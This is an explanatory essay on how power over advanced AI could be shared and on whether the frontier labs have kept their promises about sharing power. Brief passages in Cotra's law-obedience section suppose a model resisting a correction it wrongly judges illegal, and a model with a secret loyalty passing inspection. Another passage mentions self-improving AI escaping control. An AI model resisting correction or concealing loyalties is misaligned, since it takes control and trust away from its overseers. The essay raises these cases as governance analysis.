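He proposes a commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, in which researchers from many institutions would share frontier-scale compute, advanced models and technical staff. He expects this to make AI safer, because medicine and aviation improved when outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. An independent team with access to a model might catch an error that the model's developer had missed or had a commercial reason to ignore.

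The comparison with the early internet, whose open protocols let anyone build on it, is less convincing. People can copy a protocol for almost nothing, while by Konwinski's own estimate, training a frontier model costs billions of dollars. He admits that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push researchers towards methods the labs overlook. Such a commons could check the labs' work but not replace them. It would also need rules about who gets access, which would give it some gatekeeping power too.

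### How many people's values should shape the future?

If a small group gained lasting control, its moral mistakes could last too. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers how many "powerholders" would give the best chance of a very good future. One benefit of having more is better reflection, because a lone dictator would hear mostly from yes-men, while even ten to a hundred people with different views could challenge one another as equals.

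Another benefit is moral trade, in which people with different values make deals that each prefers to no deal. Suppose everyone has a private project, but also values each dollar spent on a shared good a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on that project. Acting alone, nobody would pay for the shared good. But if *N* people agree to give a dollar each, each person gives up one dollar of private value and gains *N*/1,000, so the deal breaks even at 1,000 people and benefits everyone in it above that number. More generally, if people value a dollar spent on the shared good at a fraction *m* of a dollar spent on their own project, the deal breaks even at 1/*m* people.

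Forethought also models the chance of including rare people with unusually good values, whom it calls "bodhisattvas". It assumes that most other people care little about the distant parts of the universe, so a few bodhisattvas could buy the resources there cheaply. "Rivals" want the same resources for incompatible purposes. In the model, the world achieves a share *B*/(*B* + *R*) of the possible value, where *B* and *R* are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals.

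If one person in 10,000 belongs to each group, adding powerholders helps until there are enough to make both groups likely to appear. After that, the expected share stays at about half. The picture changes if one person in a million is a "destroyer" who would reduce the value to zero:

| Powerholders | Expected share of value, no destroyers | Expected share, one destroyer per million people |
|---|---|---|
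| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

The figures in the last column fall because one person can decide the outcome for everybody, which is also the cause of the unilateralist's curse. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that anyone would have such destructive power, partly because the other powerholders could anticipate it.

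Across its models, Forethought puts the best number of powerholders at between 10,000 and a million. Even a million is about one in 8,000 people alive today, so the result is a much stronger argument against a coup by 20 people than for equal power. But the models leave out fairness and the bad character of people who seize power, and Forethought thinks that including these would raise the number. The inputs are guesses, and the models assume that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do, whereas colleagues who staged a coup together would be much more alike.

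### Equal access and unequal resources

Giving everybody the same model does not give them the same power. If one person spends $20 a month running it and a company spends $20 million, the company can buy a million times as much AI work. Even if results rose only with the square root of spending, the company would get a thousand times as much done. It may also have private data, factories and lawyers that the individual lacks.

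The gap matters most when people compete. A patient who gets a correct diagnosis benefits however many computers a bank owns, but a tenant with one AI lawyer may still lose to a landlord with a thousand. Inequality could grow even with wide access if automation moves income from labour to capital, which Forethought notes is much more unequally distributed.

Supporters of wide access can answer that restricting the model would widen the gap, and that people don't need equal resources if defence requires few of them, as the top row of the aggressor table illustrates. Both replies are reasonable, but the case for wide access still depends on other measures, such as taxes, competition law and public compute.

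Competition among many AI users could also push people out of decisions without anyone planning it, which is known as gradual disempowerment. Dickens argues that competition would raise the risk of catastrophe, and he considers this one of the less obvious problems with democratising AI. He thinks a gradual process might keep power balanced, but that it would not happen automatically. He would rather pause frontier development altogether.

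### Disagreements about facts and values

The speed of progress affects nearly every argument for spreading AI. As Buterin observed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a leader's relative advantage grows only if progress is faster than exponential. Steady growth gives rivals time to respond and institutions time to build defences, but in an intelligence explosion, a commons that took three years to set up might arrive too late.

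Kapoor and colleagues report some evidence for the slower view. They asked AI agents to conduct open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. AI has improved much faster on tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. The dispute is partly about whether AI research itself is more like a proof or an open-ended project. Repeating the open-ended research tests on new models would help to settle that. Similarly, records of attacks and repairs would help to show whether attackers or defenders are gaining.

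If AI progress is very fast and liability rules are not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a weekly authorisation. Although Buterin favours decentralisation, this power would be highly centralised, since any one of the bodies could halt the industry. But the authorisation would cover every chip or none, so none of the bodies could switch off its enemies' chips while keeping its own running.

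Better measurements would not settle how much risk people should accept to avoid domination. Suppose everyone agreed that spreading AI would raise the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points and lower the chance of a permanent dictatorship by five. Spreading it would then be better only for someone who thought the dictatorship more than 40% as bad as the catastrophe. People could still disagree about how bad the two outcomes are relative to each other, and those who expected to belong to the ruling group might think the dictatorship less bad than others would.

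## Which ways of sharing AI transfer control, and which only transfer use?

People who agree that advanced AI should spread still have to decide what to hand over. In their June plan for OpenAI, Altman and Pachocki set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and the chance of a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates. They presented wide access as a way to distribute power. But a personal AGI that runs on OpenAI's computers only gives people use of the system, and a share in prosperity only gives them income. Neither lets them decide how OpenAI trains a model or when it withdraws one. A simple way to test whether a method of sharing transfers control is to ask who could undo it next week.

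### Access on the owner's terms

A subscription is the cheapest way to share AI and the easiest for the owner to change or cancel. Businesses usually connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the amount of text. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to its Kimi K3 model and $15 per million it produces, according to the programmer Willison (2026). A customer can build a whole business on an API, but the business stops if the model's owner closes the account.

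Staged access gives chosen users a model earlier than the public, or with fewer safeguards. A lab might let hospitals and banks use a model that is good at hacking to repair their software for three months before putting it on general sale. The lab picks these users and can drop them. Everyone else has to wait, and a large company will usually qualify more easily than a lone researcher.

Sometimes the last stage is releasing the weights. Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot could have withdrawn the model before it published the weights, but not afterwards.

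Portability lets customers leave one provider for another. Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, describes an API compatible with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so a programmer can switch an existing product to K3 without rewriting most of it. Programs that discard the model's reasoning do need changes, because K3 must receive its own earlier reasoning, unaltered, at each turn of a conversation. The customer also has to pay for tests, because instructions that work well on one model may fail on another.

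Being able to switch providers gives customers no control over any model, but it limits the owner's power over them, because it is hard to exploit someone who can move to a competitor in a day. Cotra describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable at present. Switching would offer little protection if one lab pulled far ahead or if every provider adopted the same rule.

### The cost of running an open model

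Open weights transfer much more control. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, retrain it and keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 allows all of this free for internal use, but a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement if its group takes in more than $20 million in any 12 months. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers offering K3 on one marketplace, most at Moonshot's own price, so customers initially gained a choice of suppliers but little or no discount.

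Someone who uses an open model through a cloud company may also have fewer rights than someone who downloads it. Databricks, for example, forbids customers from using its hosted Kimi models, or their output, to build a competing model.

Running the model privately takes expensive equipment, because the weights normally have to fit in the fast memory of the chips that run it. If a model has a trillion parameters (individual weights) and stores each in 4 bits, the weights take up

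10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 500 gigabytes

At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would need 2,000 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to four bits, they need 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so the compressed weights alone need at least four H200s.

In practice four are too few, since the chips also need working memory for the conversation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters and takes up about 555 gigabytes. The full model cannot run on four H200s with usable working memory, according to *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, the documentation for a cut-down version. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*, for an earlier model in the same family, lists eight H200s as the smallest workable set. GMI Cloud rents H200s at $2.60 an hour each, so eight would cost $20.80 an hour, or about $182,000 a year if run continuously.

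K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes of files. Like many recent models, it is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parts for each token. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time. This saves computation but little memory, because the next token may need different parts. In *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), the cloud company Hyperstack describes running K3 on 32 older Nvidia chips for $64 an hour.

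At Moonshot's API price, $64 buys about 4.3 million output tokens. Ignoring the charge for input, a private copy on those chips saves money only for someone who needs more than that every hour, or about 1,200 tokens a second. A hospital might pay extra for privacy, or to be sure that nobody can change the model. Most individuals could not afford to, so permission to download puts a frontier-scale model within reach of companies, universities and governments, but not of everyone.

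Even an organisation with its own copy of a model may depend on someone else's machines to run it. TechNode carried a report in November that Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to the Chinese company Tencent under American pressure. Governments can also discourage use of the model itself. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, reports that the US government has debated ways to block or discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models. A ban could stop law-abiding companies from using these models even if they already had the files.

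### Publishing the recipe and lending the machines

Like most open-weight models, K3 was released without its training data and code. Nvidia's page on the model lists both the size of the training data and Moonshot's method of collecting it as undisclosed. A full release includes the data and code, so others can look for errors, check claims and repeat the work with changes.

Marin, which began at Stanford University, goes further by publishing its work during training. Its largest model, Marin 535B, has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) describes how the project put the code, data recipe, training curves and failed experiments online. The team also published a prediction of the model's score before the run ended, which lets outsiders judge how well the team understands its own methods. The model finished its main training on 5 November,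 according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026).

Nobody can withdraw this material, but using all of it is expensive. The training run occupied 11 racks of 72 Nvidia chips for just under three months. At about $6 an hour for each chip, a typical rental price for that generation, repeating it would cost around $10 million. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated computing, so Marin did not have to raise that money. The foundation cannot take back the finished model, but it could decline to support the next one.

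Public compute spreads the ability to build AI by lending researchers machines that taxpayers have paid for. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public computers in the European Union, which engineers had considered unfeasible. A public body decides who gets time on such machines and can refuse to renew it. If the terms of the grant allow researchers to keep the resulting model, they can still control it after their access to the machines ends. Konwinski's proposed research commons would work in much the same way.

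### Training spread over many sites

Another approach is to pool computers that belong to different people. The difficulty is communication. In a common form of ordinary training, many chips work on different examples and average their proposed changes to the weights after every step. If a model has *N* parameters, each change takes *b* bits and the connection carries *u* bits a second, then sending the changes and receiving the average takes

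2*Nb* ÷ *u* seconds

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train a model of 671 billion parameters over a home connection of 60 million bits a second, using 32 bits for each parameter's change. Each exchange of these changes would take about eight days. Training would need about 235,000 exchanges, which would take some 5,000 years.

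Low-communication training makes exchanges rarer and smaller. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, every site starts with the same weights and trains alone for up to 500 steps. The sites then average their total changes, update the shared weights and begin again. Exchanging once every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years of communication to ten, and sending each change in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut that to about 15 months. Some systems also send only the largest changes and save the rest for later rounds.

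The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which makes training less efficient. Using eight sites instead of one reduces quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Epoch AI estimates, by rough extrapolation, that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result.

*Covenant-72B*, a model with 72 billion parameters, shows that the method can work among strangers. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that participants trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, and could join or leave without being on an approved list. They compressed the data they exchanged by a factor of more than 146. There were about 20 participants, each with eight powerful Nvidia chips. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the result resembled a good model from 2023 or 2024 (Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*).

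Each participant in Covenant had to hold the entire model, which required equipment that rents for about $50 an hour. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes an alternative that divides the model into 16 consecutive pieces and puts each on a separate chip, so taking part could cost as little as $1.25 an hour. The test used 48 chips at five American data centres and ran at about 65% of the speed of chips housed together. But the developer stopped it after two days to save money, when the model had been trained on only 1.1 billion tokens. Orion had more parameters than Covenant but received far less training.

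A standard approximation for the computation in training is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. It gives these totals for the two distributed runs:

| Model | Who supplied the computers | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | One developer, from several rental companies | About 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Covenant-72B | About 20 participants | About 5 × 10²³ |
| Marin 535B | One project, with donated compute | About 3 × 10²⁴ |
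| Grok 4, xAI's frontier model of 2025 | One company | Roughly 5 × 10²⁶ |

Covenant used about a thousandth of the computation of Grok 4, which is no longer at the frontier. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest distributed training runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If these trends continued, distributed training would take another five and a half years to catch up, though participants might not have enough computers to sustain that growth. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. A network as valuable as Bitcoin's could have completed a frontier training run in 2025, but Bitcoin, unlike Folding@home, pays people to take part.

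Spreading the machines across different sites does not by itself spread control. Orion's developer chose and rented all 48 chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a newer version of DiLoCo that Google developed to train models across distant data centres, and a company that owns every site keeps all the control. Covenant's developers, however, published the weights, so anyone can now run that model without them.

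*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a system in which people train and run a model together but none of them holds all the weights. No member could leave with a working copy or run the model without the others. That might deter theft, but it would give considerable power to whoever controlled the shared software.

Independent networks also make regulation harder. Epoch AI points out that many plans for monitoring AI assume that powerful models come from a few large data centres, which inspectors can find. With a network of thousands of small sites, regulators would have no single building to inspect or owner they could order to stop.

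### Selling outsiders the models that labs use

Cotra's two proposals deal with a lab that has no close competitor. The first would require labs to let anyone buy access to any model they use internally. Labs would keep the weights and make every decision about training, so the rule would transfer only use. It could still prevent the exclusive access that makes a coup easier, because courts, opposition parties and the armed forces could use the same model as a lab's chief executive.

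A duty to sell any model a lab uses internally would conflict with safety, because labs learn about a model's dangers partly by using it themselves. A lab might have to release a model before it had finished testing it. If a model was too good at hacking for general sale, staff couldn't use it at all, even just to repair software. Legislators could exempt safety testing, or let labs sell a version with more safeguards, but each exception would give insiders back some of their advantage. Rivals could also train on the outputs of every model the lab sold, which would help them catch up and leave less time for safety work.

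Cotra says a third party would have to verify compliance. The inspectors would need a complete list of the models running on the lab's computers, and would need to check that the internal and commercial versions had identical weights. They would also have to check prices, delays and computing limits. Otherwise a lab could charge a million dollars a question for its best model, or let its staff run it for hours on a problem while limiting customers to ten seconds. Even a lab that complied fully could run far more copies than most buyers could afford.

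### Training models to obey the law

Under Cotra's second proposal, labs would train models to obey the law rather than the company. They would also need internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to do otherwise. If an executive ordered the company's AI to falsify election records, it should refuse. Unlike compulsory sales, this would move some control out of the lab, because legislatures and courts would help determine what the model refused.

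For safety, developers must also be able to stop and correct a faulty model. A model that put its own reading of the law above the company's instructions might resist a correction that it wrongly classified as illegal. The rule would have to protect the lab's power to shut a model down without letting the lab use it for crimes. Laws also conflict across borders, change slowly and permit many harmful things, and in a dictatorship obeying them may mean obeying the dictator.

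Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense over Claude's limits shows how the difficulty arises in a democracy. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, so a model limited only by the law would have suited it. Cotra's proposal could allow additional limits, but someone would have to decide who may set them.

An inspector could test a model by giving it illegal orders that appear to come from the chief executive. But a model with a secret loyalty might pass. The inspector would also need to examine the training data, the instructions and the records of who changed the weights, and confirm that the model in use is the one inspected. It is probably easier to establish that no single person could alter a training run unnoticed than to predict what a model would do during a coup.

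### Shares in the income

The Windfall Clause would share a lab's income through a pledge to donate part of any enormous profits. At the suggested threshold of 1% of world output, the lab would owe nothing until its profits passed roughly a trillion dollars a year. A binding contract could make the pledge hard to withdraw, but the lab's owners would still make every decision about its models.

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give citizens a stake in the growth AI produces. According to PYMNTS, Altman suggested to President Trump that shares in AI companies could seed such a fund, which could then pay Americans directly, as Alaska does with oil money. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump showed interest, but that in June the White House had not specified how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one. The commerce secretary favoured a sovereign wealth fund,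 which is a state-owned investment fund, while the treasury secretary preferred to put the equity into "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for children.

Two earlier deals show that income from a company and control over it can be separate. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion in grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 10% stake without votes or board seats. The stake has since gained more than 500%, according to Better Than Random's *Wind of change*. By contrast, the government took a "golden share" in US Steel when it approved the company's sale to Nippon Steel, as American Action Forum notes. A golden share typically carries a veto over certain decisions, even if it brings in little money.

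Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to receive both money from the largest AI companies and shareholder votes in them. His bill, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on these companies' stock. The tax would apply to companies once they had $200 million in annual AI sales, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary*. His office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion. An annual dividend of 5% would distribute $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American.

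Under the bill, a seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. Without votes, the shares would pay the same $1,000 but would not change who makes decisions about the models. The president would nominate the commission's members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Their influence would depend partly on how many votes the companies' other shares carried.

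Sanders's bill would transfer control to the public's representatives, but it would also concentrate some of that control in seven people. They would vote large blocks of shares in every leading American lab at once, and could coordinate competitors that now check one another. People who fear a takeover led by a head of government may find this more worrying than private ownership. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

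A dividend can still give people some independence, especially if AI has taken their jobs. But it might make their government more cautious about restraining the labs, because any rule that cut their profits would also shrink voters' payments.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it transfers | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription or API | Use | The owner |
| Staged access | Earlier or less restricted use | The owner |
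| Portability | The ability to change supplier | Owners, by making their systems incompatible |
| Open weights | Control of one model's copies | Nobody can recall the copies, but a cloud company can withdraw rented machines |
| Full release of data and code | The ability to check and repeat the training | Nobody, once others have copies |
| Public compute | Time on machines, and often control of the resulting model | The public body, for the machine time only |
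| Distributed training | A part in building a model, and control of copies if the group publishes the weights | The group or the authors of its software, until the weights are public |
| Compulsory sale of internal models | Use of the same models as the lab | Legislators, or a regulator that grants exemptions |
| Models trained to obey the law | Some control over refusals, to legislatures and courts | Legislators, or anyone able to retrain the model unnoticed |
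| Windfall clause | Income | The lab, unless the contract binds it |
| Public fund without votes | Income | Legislators |
| Public fund with votes | Income and some control of the company | Legislators |

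## What have the labs promised about sharing power, and which promises have they kept?

Since 2018 the frontier labs have promised, among other things, to limit their investors' profits, publish their models and stop work if it became too dangerous. Most of these promises are in dated documents, so outsiders can compare them with what the labs did later. Below, a promise is broken if the lab acted against it while it was in force, revised if the lab changed or withdrew the terms first, and too vague to judge if no particular act would clearly break it.

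### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests that this would typically apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The aim was to avoid a late race that left no time for safety precautions.

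OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that shares its values and is close to building AGI first. OpenAI has never invoked this clause. It decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is, so it could decline to help indefinitely without clearly breaking its promise.

The clause is still formally in force. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general made it a condition that the new company use the Charter's principles, according to Delaware News (2025). But Altman's five principles of April 2026 leave the clause out. They mention only periods when OpenAI will need to "collaborate with" governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts before going further, which is a weaker commitment than to stop competing. In the same statement, Altman promises openness about when,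 how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he does not mention the Charter. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, called on OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the clause and to describe any preparations for using it.

### The profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company to raise money and capped what investors could earn from it. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for the first investors at 100 times their investment and expected lower caps for later ones. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI presented the cap as a way to share the benefits of AGI and to remove the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit.

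Altman announced the end of the cap in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published in May of that year. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He also wrote that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions. Fortune (2025) reported his view that easier access to capital would help OpenAI buy other companies. Since October 2025 every shareholder has held ordinary stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, began with a 26% stake and the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

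Whether the nonprofit gains or loses from this depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose that investors and staff could together have received at most $1 trillion under the cap, and that they were first in line. Ignoring the extra shares and any later dilution, the nonprofit would receive:

| Value OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
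| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, and much worse if it becomes one of the dominant institutions in the world economy, the outcome the cap guarded against. Altman's explanation is reasonable as long as many labs compete, but less than a year later he warned that a handful of companies might hold the power.

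### Computing power for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

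One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had defined how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the second reading the promise would not fall due until July 2027, but before then OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use the computers, so it is fair to call the promise broken. OpenAI could also keep it much more easily now, because its computing budget has grown so much that a fifth of what it had secured by mid-2023 must be a small part of the total.

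### OpenAI's principles and plan of 2026

Altman's April principles are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Democratisation means that democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI, but the statement does not name a decision OpenAI would hand over or a body to receive it. Altman also reserves the right, under adaptability, to trade some empowerment for more resilience. Critics could therefore struggle to show that OpenAI had broken either principle.

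The promise to spend the Foundation's money on resilience is more definite. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, had already announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and technical defences against AI's risks. Taylor did not say how the Foundation would divide the money or by when it would spend it.

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing and published "Built to benefit everyone: our plan", as NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* reported. The plan, also titled *Built for broad benefit*, proposes an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when safety required it. Altman and Pachocki give a date for only one goal, the automation of research. They think AI may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research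 by March 2028. They set no date for giving everyone a personal AGI and no measure of how widely power should spread. A personal AGI for everyone on Earth would also be an enormous market for a company about to sell shares, so the goal is little evidence of whether OpenAI would share power against its own interests.

Altman's 2025 letter included a more modest aim, to "open source very capable models". OpenAI partly met it that year by releasing two smaller open-weight models.

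### Anthropic's promise to pause

On 26 January 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might not have the institutions to handle it (Kahn, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, 2026). He counted AI companies among those who might abuse that power. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had become concentrated in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident". These remarks do not commit Anthropic to anything it could keep or break.

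Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, Anthropic was committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that obligation.

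Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The capability levels had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- One company could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

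Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote had always contained an escape clause. At first the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to any competitor about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. They fault Anthropic for letting people believe that the pledge was binding. They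 also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive measures.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. But it no longer promises to protect against theft by most state-backed hackers, and instead recommends that the whole industry do so. That standard is less demanding than the one RAND called impossible.

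The new policy requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and when every competitor with one can show strong safety measures that Anthropic cannot yet match. Neither applies in a close race with at least one careless rival. The leading labs are close together, so the conditions might well not be met when a pause would matter most.

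In November, Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next training run and paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures caught up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is some evidence that it will still give up revenue for safety. But the pause also widens the gap between the models Anthropic has internally and those it releases, so a lab can keep a promise about safety while concentrating power.

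### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that researches and campaigns on AI risk, published the MisAnthropic Statement. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that such systems could escape people's control and leave power in few hands (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The organisers also cite the removal of the pause commitment. Six days later, the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, including winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026).

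The signatories wanted different things. Constantin (2026) noted in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they included Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. Some of them presumably think that Anthropic is too reckless and others that it wants too much control over everyone else. Their signatures show how widely people distrust the company, but not that it broke a particular promise. The statement mainly accuses Anthropic of inconsistency, but Anthropic has never hidden that it is trying to build the technology it warns about.

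### Meta, xAI and Google

Meta made the broadest promise about open release. In a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that publishing model weights would help prevent a few companies from holding all the power. Meta's licence at the time still required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, which excluded its largest rivals. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. Meta had thus replaced its general commitment with case-by-case decisions.

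xAI's founder, Elon Musk, sued OpenAI in early 2024 for abandoning its original mission, and soon afterwards promised to publish the weights of xAI's model, Grok, within the week. xAI did so. It published Grok 2 in August 2025, about six months after releasing the model's successor. Outsiders thus received a copy that was a generation old, and its licence barred them from using it to train other models.

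xAI also began as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024. The change had attracted so little notice that Altman's letter of May 2025 still listed xAI as an example of a lab with that structure.

Google publishes the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models, but has not promised to do the same for Gemini, its flagship. Its best-known commitment, made in June 2018 after employees protested against a military contract, was not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google dropped both restrictions in February 2025, with Demis Hassabis and a colleague arguing that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. The restrictions mattered for the distribution of power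 because a group that wanted to seize a country would need weapons and surveillance.

| Date of promise | Promise | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI will stop competing with a safer project close to AGI and assist it | The Charter still contains the clause, but OpenAI has never used it | Too vague to judge |
| June 2018 | Google will not build AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Google removed the exclusions in February 2025 | Revised |
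| March 2019 | OpenAI will cap investors' returns | OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025 | Revised |
| July 2023 | OpenAI will give 20% of its secured compute to controlling superintelligence | The team received far less, according to people familiar with its work | Broken |
| September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic replaced the duty with narrower conditions in February 2026 | Revised |
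| March 2024 | xAI will publish Grok's weights | xAI published them within the week | Kept |
| July 2024 | Meta will publish its models' weights | Zuckerberg made this a case-by-case choice in July 2025 | Revised |
| May 2025 | OpenAI will open "very capable models" | OpenAI released two smaller models | Kept in part |
| April 2026 | OpenAI will support democratic decisions about AI | OpenAI's statement named no decision or body | Too vague to judge |
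| June 2026 | OpenAI will give everyone a personal AGI | OpenAI set no date | Too vague to judge |

### Scoring the pledges of 2023

A list like this depends on which promises its compiler picks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to be more systematic in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. They covered matters such as testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and reporting what models can do. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, for 480 scores across the 16 companies. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the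 remaining scores.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Meta and Amazon both scored 66.7%, and Apple came last at 13.3%. The average was 53.3%. xAI was not a signatory. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

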